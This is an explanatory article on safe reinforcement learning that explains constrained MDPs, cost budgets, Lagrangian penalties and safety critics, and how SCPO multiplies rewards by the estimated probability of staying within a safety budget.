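# Safety critics and rewards weighted by the probability of staying safe

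## Reinforcement learning with safety constraints

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a number called the reward scores the result, and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded behaviour more frequent. Engineers use it to control robots, build game-playing programs and fine-tune language models. Safe reinforcement learning deals with agents that must also stay within limits, such as a delivery robot that should arrive quickly without running into people. One of its tools is the safety critic, a learned function that estimates how likely an agent is to break a safety constraint from a given situation onward. Some training methods multiply the agent's reward by the estimated probability of staying safe, so that dangerous actions earn little or no reward.

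### Rewards, values and policies

A household robot has to cross a room from the door to its charging dock. At each moment the robot is in a state $s$ (its position, its speed, the furniture around it) and takes an action $a$, such as rolling forward or turning. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights. Each action leads to a reward $r$ and a new state. The sequence of states and actions in one run is called a trajectory.

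Suppose the designer sets a reward of 10 for reaching the dock and 0 for everything else. A discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards worth less. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, and suppose there are two ways across the room. The short way passes close to a table with a vase on it and takes five steps, so the reward comes with the fifth action and the return is $10 \times 0.9^4$, about 6.56. The long way goes around the sofa in nine steps, for a return of $10 \times 0.9^8$, about 4.30.

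The value function $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ before an action is chosen. The advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, is how much better an action is than the policy's average. If the untrained robot is equally likely to pick either way, $V$ at the door is 5.43. The advantage is then +1.13 for setting out on the short way and −1.13 for setting out on the long way.

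The robot has to learn these values. An actor-critic method does this by training two networks together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates $V$. After each step, the algorithm can compare the outcome with the critic's prediction by computing $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, where $s'$ is the new state. One step down the short way brings no reward and leads to a state worth 7.29, so the difference is $0.9 \times 7.29 - 5.43$, which is again 1.13. The algorithm then makes actions with positive advantage more probable and actions with negative advantage less probable.

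Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is an actor-critic method that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. It collects a batch of experience and makes several passes over it, which risks changing the policy too much on the strength of a few runs. PPO therefore looks at the ratio $\rho$ between an action's new and old probability and maximizes

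$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2. Once the ratio has moved that far in the favourable direction, moving it further gains nothing. On seven simulated robot tasks, with a random policy at 0 and the best result on each task at 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without it. For what follows, the important point is that reward reaches the policy only through the advantage. Anyone who alters the reward, or the advantage itself, alters what the agent learns to do.

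### A separate cost and a budget

The reward in this example doesn't depend on the vase, so PPO will push the robot towards the short way even if this breaks the vase. *SCPO* (Mhamed and Gu, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns a large reward for speed and so runs a higher risk of collisions.

The usual remedy is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process is the mathematical model of the robot's task: the states, the actions, the reward, and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, which depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a second signal, the cost $c(s,a)$, which is never negative and records safety violations, and a budget $d$ for the total cost of a run. If $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected return of a policy and $J_C(\pi)$ its expected total cost, the problem is

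$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

Each touch of the vase might cost 1. Other costs are naturally sums, such as the energy an electric car spends on a trip, which must stay below the charge in its battery (*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). In the experiments in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), simulated robots have a cost budget of 25 for a run of up to 1,000 steps. In the running tasks, each step above a speed limit costs 1. Value and advantage are defined for cost as they are for reward, with $c$ in place of $r$, and a second critic can learn them.

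A designer could instead write safety into the reward and deduct points for touching the vase. Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue against this in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the paper that introduced OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, a suite of simulated robot tasks. Nobody can work out before training which deduction will produce the level of safety they want. If the deduction is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. A fixed deduction also ignores the training period, when a real robot can already do damage. Ray, Achiam and Amodei conjecture that a cost function would transfer between jobs better than a reward function, since a rule against striking humans holds whatever the robot is building.

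Someone still has to write the cost function, and if they get it wrong, constraints have just moved the problem from the reward function to the cost function. Ray and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that the techniques for learning reward functions from human data can learn cost functions too. That seems right, but it partly answers the objection, because a budget limits only the harm that the cost signal records, so it does not protect the carpet if nobody thought to record damage to it.

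### Average cost and the probability of a violation

The budget in a CMDP applies to the average over many runs, and very different behaviour can produce the same average. Suppose two robots make 100 runs each, and both average one touch of the vase per run. The first might touch it once in every run, while the second touches it 100 times in one run and never in the other 99.

| | One violation in every run | 100 violations in one run out of 100 |
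|---|---|---|
| Average cost per run | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of at least one violation | 1 | 0.01 |
| Probability of a cost above 25 | 0 | 0.01 |

Both robots meet a budget of 1 for the expected cost. If at most 5% of runs may contain any violation, the first robot fails and the second passes. If the designer can tolerate some touching but requires that no single run cost more than 25, the first robot becomes the safer one, and is perfectly safe under this rule. So "unsafe trajectory" needs a definition before anyone can estimate its probability. It may mean a trajectory that enters a forbidden state, or one that exceeds a cost budget.

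Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy $(1-\delta)$-safe if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every state of the trajectory lies in a safe set. They object to expected-cost limits for safety-critical uses on the ground that such a limit can accept violations in all trajectories, so long as the total stays low enough. The two kinds of limit do have a fixed relation, which Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out:

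$$P(\text{at least one unsafe step}) \le E[\text{number of unsafe steps}].$$

This holds because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, and the probabilities of an unsafe step, summed over all steps, equal the expected number of unsafe steps. The first robot has a probability of 1 of taking at least one unsafe step and the second has a probability of 0.01, but the expected number of unsafe steps is 1 for both.

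A designer who wants a violation probability of at most 1% can therefore require the expected number of violations to be at most 0.01 and use the standard algorithms. This requirement is overly cautious, because it rules out the second robot, which meets the 1% limit exactly. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a purpose-built cost function. A suitable limit on expected cost is sufficient for the probability limit (exactly so when there is no discounting), but the two are not equivalent.

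Most algorithms nevertheless use expected cost. The survey by Wachi and colleagues lists more than twenty that do, and four that use the probability of any violation. One reason is that an expected sum of costs has the same mathematical form as an expected sum of rewards, so the same methods work for both. Whether a violation occurs depends on the whole run, and Chen and Paternain point out that estimates of how to adjust the policy to change the probability of a violation are very noisy when runs are long.

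Trained agents can also meet a limit on average cost while far exceeding it in their worst runs. Tetteh and Fleming tested policies from five standard algorithms, with 100 test runs per policy. On one navigation task, Constrained Policy Optimization had an average cost of 19, within the limit of 25, but the worst tenth of its runs averaged 139. Its return was also poor, at 2.9 compared with about 25 for the three best performers. Those three exceeded even the average limit, with mean costs between 47 and 52, and their worst tenths averaged between 110 and 134. These figures come from three training runs per algorithm, and they show how bad the worst runs were, not how often bad runs occurred.

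### Penalties and Lagrange multipliers

The penalty method turns the constrained problem back into an ordinary one by subtracting a multiple of the cost from the reward:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, c(s,a), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

Suppose the robot touches the vase in 20% of runs on the short route and a floor lamp in 5% of runs on the long route. Each touch has a cost of 1, and costs are not discounted. The two routes are then worth $6.56 - 0.2\lambda$ and $4.30 - 0.05\lambda$. The short route past the vase is best when $\lambda$ is below about 15, and the long route around the sofa is best between 15 and 86. Above 86 both routes have negative value, so the robot does best to stay at the door. These thresholds depend on the rewards, the discount and the accident rates. The designer rarely knows the accident rates in advance, so choosing a fixed $\lambda$ is largely guesswork.

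A Lagrange multiplier is a $\lambda$ that the algorithm adjusts during training until the policy meets the budget. The objective becomes

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big),$$

and training alternates between improving the policy for the current $\lambda$ and updating $\lambda$ itself, which rises when the measured cost is above $d$ and falls, though never below zero, when the cost is under it. The designer now chooses a budget, which has a plain meaning, and leaves the exchange rate between reward and cost to the algorithm. The trouble is that the exchange rate may never settle. With a budget of 0.1 touches per run, the robot overspends on the short way and underspends on the long way, so $\lambda$ can climb past 15, the robot switches routes, $\lambda$ sinks again, and the robot switches back. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise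 Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes instability as a broadly recognized difficulty even for methods with a single multiplier. Large values of $\lambda$ bring a further risk, according to *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), because they force abrupt changes to the policy.

In the actor-critic form used in *SGPC* (2026), one critic estimates future reward, another estimates future cost, and the actor maximizes $Q_R(s,a) - \lambda Q_C(s,a)$. For any given $\lambda$, a large enough reward outweighs the estimated danger. Replacing the cost budget with a limit on violation probability does not remove the problem, because the reward from unsafe runs still counts. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) documents controllers that steer into violations, within the permitted share of runs, because doing so lowers the performance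 cost they minimize, which is separate from any safety cost. In the paper's simplest test environment, this performance cost averaged 0.96 in unsafe runs and 16.38 in safe ones. The paper proposes counting performance only in the runs that satisfy the constraint. Mhamed and Gu apply a similar idea to each reward separately, multiplying it by a safety critic's estimate instead of subtracting a penalty.

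## What a safety critic estimates and how it is trained

To multiply a reward by the probability of staying safe, an agent needs an estimate of that probability, which a safety critic provides. Suppose the household robot has to pass three chairs in a row, and under its present policy it has a 10% chance of bumping into each chair it reaches. Its safety probability $q$ at the start of the row is the probability that it gets past all three, $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.729$, and its violation probability is 0.271. The critic has to learn to estimate these probabilities for every state and action without knowing the 10% figure.

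### The violation probability and its recursion

Let $c$ be 1 if the current state breaks the constraint and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose that a run ends at the first violation. For a policy $\pi$, the violation probability after taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = P(\text{a violation now or later} \mid s, a, \pi), \qquad q(s,a) = 1 - Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a).$$

The run ends at the first violation, so it contains at most one unsafe step, and the expected number of unsafe steps equals the probability of a violation. A safety critic can therefore learn much like an ordinary value function, with $c$ in place of the reward.

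If the current state already breaks the constraint, the violation probability is 1. Otherwise all the risk lies ahead, and the violation probability is the average of its value at the next step, taken over the states that may follow and the actions the policy may choose there. One equation covers both cases:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma\, E\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\big].$$

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) gives the recursion in this form. The discount $\gamma$ can differ from the one for rewards, and only $\gamma = 1$ yields the true probability. Unlike the usual recursion for values, this one includes the factor $(1-c)$, which cuts off everything after the first violation and so keeps the result between 0 and 1.

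For the row of chairs, with $\gamma = 1$, the calculation starts at the third chair and works backwards. The risk on approaching the third chair is 0.1. On approaching the second it is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$, and on approaching the first it is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.19 = 0.271$. Adding the three hazards would give 0.3, which is the expected number of bumps for a robot that carries on after each one.

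### Learning from whole runs and from single steps

The failure signal $c$ is the only feedback used to train the critic. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) point out that it is easy to tell when a robot has fallen over or dropped an object, but much harder to specify in advance the conditions that lead to these failures. So the designer marks the failures, and the critic learns which earlier situations tend to precede them.

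The simplest way to do this uses whole runs. Every state and action in a run gets the label 1 if the run ended in a violation and 0 if it didn't, and the network learns to predict the label. Out of 1,000 runs along the chairs, about 100 will fail at the first chair, 90 at the second and 81 at the third, so the average label at the first chair is 0.271. Of the 900 runs that reach the second chair, 171 fail, so the average there is 0.19, the same value the recursion gave. These labels record actual outcomes, but training has to wait for each run to finish. In a long run, the label also depends on many later actions and chance events, so it provides little information about any single step.

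Both papers from 2020 train on single transitions instead. The algorithm stores records of a state, an action, the failure signal and the next state. For each record it computes a target from the recursion, using the critic's current estimate $\hat Q$ and an action $a'$ that it draws from the policy, and then it adjusts the network to reduce the squared error:

$$y = c + (1-c)\,\gamma\,\hat Q(s',a'), \qquad \text{loss} = \big(\hat Q(s,a) - y\big)^2.$$

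Suppose the critic's estimates start close to 0 everywhere, and the estimate at the third chair goes up after the robot hits it. On the next run, even if the robot passes the second chair without touching it, the estimate at the second chair rises because its target now includes the higher estimate at the third. Higher estimates therefore spread back to earlier points on the route, even during runs without an accident.

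The drawback is that the target contains the critic's own estimate, so an error about one state spreads to the estimates for earlier states. Implementations compute targets from a slowly changing copy of the network, which keeps the targets from changing abruptly. Thananjeyan and colleagues also pass the output through a sigmoid, which keeps it between 0 and 1. They train two critics and use the higher of the two estimates, which favours overestimating danger over underestimating it.

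No training method helps if the data contain no failures, so someone has to produce some. For a task in which a robot arm must remove one block without toppling its neighbours, Thananjeyan and colleagues steered the gripper towards the blocks and added random noise to its movements. This produced 20,000 transitions, of which 363 contained a violation. Performance was much worse when they skipped the preliminary training on these data. But 1,000 transitions were enough for good performance on the same task, so the amount of deliberate damage can be fairly small.

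### One label for a whole trajectory

The failure signals described so far mark the exact step at which something went wrong, but often nobody can supply that information. A person who watches a recording of a robot may be able to judge that the whole run was unacceptable, but not to state a cost for each action or a budget for the total. In *TRACES*, Low and Kumar (2025) address this situation with a method, TraCeS, that receives one label, safe or unsafe, for each trajectory or segment of a trajectory.

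Let $P_t$ be the estimated probability that the first $t$ steps form a safe trajectory, with $P_0 = 1$. Each step gets a score equal to the ratio of successive estimates, and the product of all the scores gives back the estimate for the whole:

$$\Delta_t = \frac{P_t}{P_{t-1}}, \qquad P_T = \Delta_1 \Delta_2 \cdots \Delta_T.$$

If the estimates after three steps are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.36, the scores are 0.9, 1 and 0.4, and the third step accounts for most of the drop. A network outputs the scores, and training adjusts them until their product predicts the labels. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. Individual steps have no labels, but a kind of step that is common in unsafe trajectories and rare in safe ones needs a low score for the products to predict the labels accurately.

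The scores can't exceed 1, so the method assumes that a trajectory never becomes safer as it goes on. Low and Kumar argue that this isn't restrictive, since past harm usually can't be undone and the common simulators don't use negative costs. The assumption would fail if the limit were on a car's net energy use and the car could recharge on the way.

$P_t$ evaluates only what has already happened. To predict future safety, TraCeS treats the logarithms of the scores as a per-step safety signal and trains a critic to estimate their discounted sum. Both the critic and the policy also receive a learned summary of the trajectory so far. Any safety critic for a cost budget needs some information about the past, because two robots in the same position have different chances of staying within budget if one has nearly used it up.

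Low and Kumar tested TraCeS on twelve simulated tasks with a hidden budget of 25, and the average cost stayed within the budget on all of them. They compared it with a Lagrangian version of PPO that had access to the true costs and the budget. On one task in which a robot moves in circles, TraCeS earned a return of 43.2, compared with 46.6 for PPO. The gap was larger on HalfCheetah, a running task, where TraCeS earned 2,373 to PPO's 3,008, or 21% less. TraCeS also assigned blame sensibly, mostly to the five steps after the total cost had passed 25. These results are weaker than they look because the reported costs are only averages and the labels came from a script that knew the true rule, so the experiment doesn't show how the method copes with human mistakes.

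### What discounting does to the estimate

Most safety critics use a discount $\gamma$ below 1, so their output is a discounted probability of violation rather than the probability itself. If a violation is certain to happen in exactly $n$ steps, the recursion gives $\gamma^n$. With a discount of 0.99, a certain violation 100 steps ahead scores about 0.37, the same as a 37% chance of an immediate one.

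| Discount | Certain violation 5 steps ahead | 10 steps ahead | 100 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.20 | below 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

The 2020 papers used discounts in the upper rows. Srinivasan and colleagues used 0.65 or 0.7, and Thananjeyan and colleagues used values from 0.5 to 0.85. With discounts this low, the critics warn only of failures that are near. In one maze task, Thananjeyan and colleagues combined a discount of 0.5 with an alarm threshold of 0.15. An unavoidable collision scores 0.125 three steps before impact and 0.25 two steps before, so the alarm goes off two steps before impact.

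One reason to accept this is that discounting rules out wrong solutions to the recursion. For a robot that circles forever in an empty room, the recursion with $\gamma = 1$ only requires each state to have the same risk as the next, so a risk of 0.5 everywhere satisfies it as well as a risk of 0 everywhere. With any discount below 1, only 0 does. Discounting also makes learning more stable, because each exact application of the recursion multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. In practice, when Thananjeyan and colleagues raised the discount, their critics gave earlier warnings, but raising it too far spread high estimates over so much of the map that safe and unsafe places became hard to tell apart.

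A discounted estimate still has an exact meaning as a probability. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, work it out for agents that must adapt to unfamiliar tasks, but it holds for ordinary agents as well. Their critic estimates safety instead of danger. Write $g_k = 1$ if step $k$ is safe and 0 if it isn't. The discounted safety value is

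$$q_\gamma(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\, E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, g_0\, g_1 \cdots g_t\Big].$$

The product $g_0 g_1 \cdots g_t$ is 1 until the first violation and 0 from then on. The weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ is the probability that a run ends after step $t$ if it has probability $1-\gamma$ of ending after each step, whatever the agent does. Li and colleagues prove that $q_\gamma$ is the probability that such a run ends before any violation.

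At a discount of 0.99, such a run lasts 99 further steps on average. An agent that is certain to crash at step 100 survives only if the run stops first, which happens with probability $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 0.63. For the same policy, this probability and the one given above, 0.37 here, always add up to 1. At a discount of 0.7, the average run lasts little more than two further steps, so anyone who reads that critic's output as the chance of completing a long task safely will judge a great many unsafe states to be safe. Li and colleagues also prove that as $\gamma$ approaches 1, the value approaches the probability of never breaking the constraint.

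### An estimate for one policy

The expectation in the recursion runs over the policy's later actions, so $q$ depends on what the agent does afterwards as well as on the current action. Suppose the robot learns to slow down once it has passed the first chair, and this cuts the hazard at each of the other two from 10% to 2%. The safety probability at the start of the row rises from 0.729 to $0.9 \times 0.98 \times 0.98$, or about 0.86, even though the room and the first action are the same. A critic that was accurate for the old policy and still outputs 0.729 is now too low. The correct value can keep changing in this way for as long as the policy keeps learning.

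Old data cause the same problem. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that if the data include a random policy's actions from early in training, a careful action can look dangerous because reckless ones followed it. They can't leave out the reckless actions, since the critic must be trained on failures too. As a compromise, they train it on a small buffer of recent runs, in which the critic had already screened the actions.

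The bias is sometimes useful. *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) trains a critic on recordings from several environments and then moves it to a new one. The recordings consist largely of accidents, so the critic starts out too pessimistic. Luo and colleagues consider this an advantage because it prevents violations early on and the estimates become less pessimistic as data from the new policy come in. It only helps if the agent can still move around enough to collect those data.

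A safety critic's estimates apply to a particular policy. In the work of Li and colleagues, this is a separate safety policy trained only to avoid violations. A value of 0.9 means that the agent would probably stay safe if the safety policy took over after the action being evaluated, not that the reward-seeking policy has a 90% chance of staying safe.

### Amounts, worst violations and probabilities

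A safety critic in this sense is easy to confuse with two other functions, partly because some authors use the name for all three. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes them. Suppose that, from a given state, a robot has no accidents in half of its runs. In each of the other runs it bumps into furniture three times, with costs of 2, 2 and 5, and keeps going. One of the other functions, a cost critic, predicts the expected total cost, which is 4.5 without discounting. The violation probability is 0.5.

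The other function comes from reachability analysis, a branch of control theory that studies which states a system can be kept out of. Its classic value function returns the worst single violation on the path ahead, which is 5 on the bad runs. It assumes that each state has only one possible future, so it doesn't directly apply to this robot. Ganai and colleagues add that it is a poor training signal. If the robot learns to avoid the two lighter bumps, the worst violation is still 5, so the value doesn't reflect the improvement.

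Their method, RESPO, replaces this function with a "reachability estimation function", which gives the probability that a run has a violation at any step. It is the maximum of the 0/1 violation signal over the steps of a run, averaged over runs. It follows the same recursion as $Q_{\text{risk}}$, with a value of 1 in an unsafe state and the average of its values over the next states otherwise.

What differs is again the policy. RESPO aims at the violation probability under the safest possible policy, $\varphi^*$, and uses it to decide how much the reward should matter in each state. If $V$ is the expected return and $V_c$ the expected discounted cost, the objective is

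$$(1-\varphi^*)\,V - \varphi^*\,V_c,$$

with the further requirement that the cost be zero where safety is achievable. Where even the safest policy would fail, the agent only tries to limit the damage. Nobody knows the safest policy in advance, so Ganai and colleagues let the estimate learn more slowly than the policy, which in theory gives the policy time to settle first. This takes careful tuning. On the two tasks where they varied the learning rate, by factors of 10 and 100, both faster and slower settings lowered the reward. With the right setting the method did well. On a task with buttons to press and moving obstacles to avoid, an earlier method that relies on the worst violation earned slightly more reward than RESPO but ran up more than three times the violations.

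### The first uses in 2020

According to Srinivasan and colleagues, a 2005 paper by Geibel and Wysotzki added a risk estimate of this kind to a standard learning algorithm. Two 2020 papers trained neural networks as safety critics, and both used them to intervene in the agent's choice of actions.

SQRL, the method of Srinivasan and colleagues, discards the policy's proposed actions whose estimated risk is above a threshold and chooses among the rest. If none is left, it takes the one with the lowest risk. The agent first practises an easier task in a setting where failures do no harm, and then uses the critic on the real task. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then had to speed up to 0.4. While learning the faster gait, it fell about 5% of the time with SQRL and about three times as often with the same preparation but no safety critic.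 The filter can be too strict. A simulated hand that had to rotate a cube dropped it less often with SQRL than with any other method, but performed worse than it did without a critic. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the filter keeps the discounted risk below the threshold, but the proof assumes that the critic makes no errors.

*Recovery RL* trains one policy to pursue the reward and a second, the recovery policy, only to lower the estimated risk. If the first policy proposes an action whose estimated risk is above the threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. The first policy's training data still record the action it proposed and what happened next, so it can learn which proposals lead to a takeover. Without this record of its proposals, the first policy rarely completed the task.

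In the block-picking task, a violation meant that any block tilted by 15 degrees or more. Over ten training runs, the version of *Recovery RL* that planned its recovery actions with a learned model of the environment completed the task more often than all the alternatives, including SQRL, and had the fewest violations. Across six simulated tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues report a ratio of successes to violations 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method's. Nearly all the competing methods used a critic trained in the same way, so the gain comes mainly from how *Recovery RL* uses the critic's estimate.

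Thananjeyan and colleagues also recorded which policy was in control when violations happened. In the block task, the recovery policy was already active in more than 95% of violations. The critic had detected the risk, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy couldn't prevent the violation. On a real surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, the recovery policy was active in none of the violations, because the critic had rated all the actions involved as safe enough.

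## Multiplying rewards by the estimated probability of safety

The methods of 2020 use a safety critic to overrule the policy's choice of action. Mhamed and Gu leave the choice to the policy and change what it earns. Their method, Safety Critic Policy Optimization (SCPO), multiplies each reward by the safety probability of the action that earned it:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a)\; q(s,a).$$

An action that always leads to a violation has $q = 0$ and earns nothing, while an action that never does keeps its full reward. If an action has a 20% risk of a violation, a reward of 10 counts as 8.

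Mhamed and Gu introduce their critic as the probability of generating an unsafe trajectory, but formally define it as the probability of generating a safe one. Only the formal definition works in their formula, which multiplies the reward by this probability. If the critic gave the probability of an unsafe trajectory, an action certain to cause a crash would keep its full reward and a harmless action would earn nothing.

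### Cancelling the return of unsafe runs

The multiplication has a more exact justification than the intuition that dangerous rewards should count for less. Let $R(\tau)$ be the return of a trajectory $\tau$, and let $f(\tau)$ be 1 if the trajectory is safe and 0 if it isn't. One could train an agent without any critic by waiting until each run ends and deleting all its rewards if it turned out to be unsafe. The agent would then maximize the expected value of $R(\tau) f(\tau)$. Mhamed and Gu prove that this equals the expected return with the weighted rewards:

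$$E\big[R(\tau)\, f(\tau)\big] = E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r_t\; q(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The proof takes four steps.

1. The return is a sum, so the left side is the sum over all steps of $\gamma^t E[r_t f(\tau)]$. It is enough to look at one step $t$.
2. Write $f_t = 1$ if the state at step $t$ is safe and 0 if not. A trajectory is safe if all its states are, so $f(\tau)$ is the product of a past part, $f_0 \cdots f_{t-1}$, and a part that covers the present and future, $f_t f_{t+1} \cdots$.
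3. Fix everything that has happened up to and including the action $a_t$. The reward and the past part are now known numbers, and only the second part is still uncertain. Its average is $q(s_t,a_t)$, by the definition of $q$. So $E[r_t f(\tau)]$ equals $E[r_t\, f_0 \cdots f_{t-1}\, q(s_t,a_t)]$.
4. The past part can now go. If it is 1, it changes nothing. If it is 0, the run has already broken the constraint, and as long as an unsafe run can never become safe again, $q(s_t,a_t)$ is 0 as well.

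The row of three chairs shows how this works in a single run. The robot has a 10% chance of bumping into each chair, and this time it earns a reward of 1 each time it sets out towards the next one, with no discount. The three rewards have weights of 0.729, 0.81 and 0.9, but any rewards after a bump have a weight of 0.

| Run | Share of runs | Return if unsafe runs score 0 | Return with weighted rewards |
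|---|---|---|---|
| Bumps into the first chair | 10% | 0 | 0.73 |
| Bumps into the second | 9% | 0 | 1.54 |
| Bumps into the third | 8.1% | 0 | 2.44 |
| Passes all three | 72.9% | 3 | 2.44 |
| Average | | 2.187 | 2.187 |

The two rules give the same average score, although no single run gets the same score under both. Under the weighted rule, a robot that hits the last chair gets the same score as one that gets past it, because the reward at each step depends on the risk the robot took, whether or not it hit the chair. The weighted scores vary much less from run to run, with a standard deviation of 0.55 compared with 1.33, which makes them easier to learn from. All this assumes the critic's $q$ is exactly right.

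Step 3 also assumes that the state and action determine the reward. Suppose an action is equally likely to bring a reward of 10 with no accident or an accident with no reward. Counting the reward from unsafe runs as zero gives an average of 5. Multiplying each reward by the probability of safety gives $10 \times 0.5$ in half the runs and zero in the rest, an average of 2.5, so the weighting penalizes the same accident twice.

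### Why the state includes the accumulated cost

Step 4 requires that violations be irreversible and that the state show whether one has happened. If the robot carries on after a bump and its critic's only input is its position, the approach to the second chair gets a weight of 0.81 whether or not the first chair is still standing. Every run then earns 2.44, and the average is too high by more than a tenth.

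In SCPO, a run is unsafe if its accumulated cost exceeds the budget $d$. Costs are never negative, so a run that exceeds its budget stays over it. Mhamed and Gu add the accumulated cost to the state, which lets the critic learn to output 0 for every state that is over budget.

The policy also needs to know the accumulated cost. The paper illustrates this with a run of ten steps, two states and a budget of 5. Time in one state earns reward but uses up the budget, so the best plan is to spend five steps there and then leave. An agent that sees only its current state can't follow this plan, because it can't tell its second step there from its fifth. It can only leave at random, so it will sometimes leave too early and sometimes too late. Including the accumulated cost in the state lets the agent leave at the right moment, but increases the number of possible states from 2 to 20.

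In tasks with continuous costs, the added variable is the share of the budget already spent,

$$z_t = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{C_t}{d},\ 0,\ 1+\Delta\Big),$$

where $C_t$ is the cost so far and $\Delta$ is a very small number. The clipping makes all states beyond the budget look alike. A run that has spent exactly its budget still counts as safe.

Mhamed and Gu tested the addition on a simulated ball that earns reward for speed and incurs a cost of 1 on each step above a speed of 2.5. They trained one policy with the accumulated cost and one without it, using the same settings. Both reached a similar return, but the policy with the accumulated cost reached it sooner. That policy accelerated and then held a constant speed, while the other accelerated and then slowed down. Their explanation is that the policy without the accumulated cost could anticipate a violation but could not tell which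 states were risky.

*Saute RL* (2022) had already put the remaining budget into the state to meet the constraint with probability one, and it includes a theoretical argument that the best policy depends on the remaining budget. Since the initial state then includes the starting budget, training can use a different budget in each run and produce a single policy for all of them. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) lists several related methods, including one that changes the budget on a schedule during training.

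### The exponent and the cost term

Multiplying a reward by the safety probability $q$ can still leave a dangerous action attractive if the reward is large enough. Mhamed and Gu therefore raise $q$ to a power $k$ and use $r\,q^k$. In their example, an action that is safe only half the time looks best at $k = 1$ but not at $k = 4$. For a whole number $k$, $q^k$ is the probability that $k$ independent runs from the same point would all stay safe. At $k = 0$ the reward is unchanged, and as $k$ grows without limit, the weighted reward approaches zero unless $q = 1$.

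For any $k$ above 1, the weighted return no longer equals the return with all unsafe runs deleted. In the row of chairs, each of the three rewards contributes 0.73 to the average at $k = 1$. At $k = 2$, they contribute 0.53, 0.59 and 0.66. The exponent applies only to the dangers still ahead of the robot, so a reward shrinks more if it comes before a danger than after it.

Two problems remain whatever the value of $k$. First, actions with the same $q$ can differ greatly in how much damage they do. Two routes may both stay within a cost budget of 25 in 90% of runs, but in the other 10%, one reaches a cost of 30 and the other 300. If their rewards are equal, their weighted rewards are equal too. Second, if the untrained policy breaks the constraint in every run, $q$ is 0 everywhere at the start of training. Every weighted reward is then 0, so the agent can't learn from these rewards which actions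 are better.

The full formula of SCPO deals with both:

$$r'(s,a) = r\,q^k - \beta\,(1-q^k)\,c,$$

where $c$ is the cost of the current step and $\beta \ge 0$ sets how much it counts. Between the two routes, the agent now prefers the one with the smaller overrun. If $q$ is 0 everywhere, only $-\beta c$ is left, so the agent starts by reducing its total cost until some of its runs are safe, and from then on reward begins to count.

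Unlike the penalty method, SCPO lets the agent use its budget without losing reward. If a run is certain to stay within the budget, $1-q^k$ is 0 on every step, including steps that incur a cost, so a policy that is always safe keeps its original return.

### The algorithm

SCPO trains three neural networks: the policy, the safety critic, and an ordinary critic that predicts the return in weighted rewards. Each round of training goes as follows.

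1. The current policy acts for 32,768 steps, and the algorithm records states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. The safety critic supplies an estimate of $q$ for every recorded action. In the simplest version, this is the critic's value for the next state, or 0 if the run is already over budget.
3. If some rewards are negative, the algorithm adds a constant, the reward bias, to all of them.
4. It replaces each reward with $r\,q^k - \beta(1-q^k)c$.
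5. It computes the advantage of each action from the new rewards. For this it uses generalized advantage estimation, which blends comparisons over one step, two steps and so on, with less weight on the longer ones.
6. It makes five passes over the data to update the policy with PPO's clipped objective and to update both critics. Then the next round begins.

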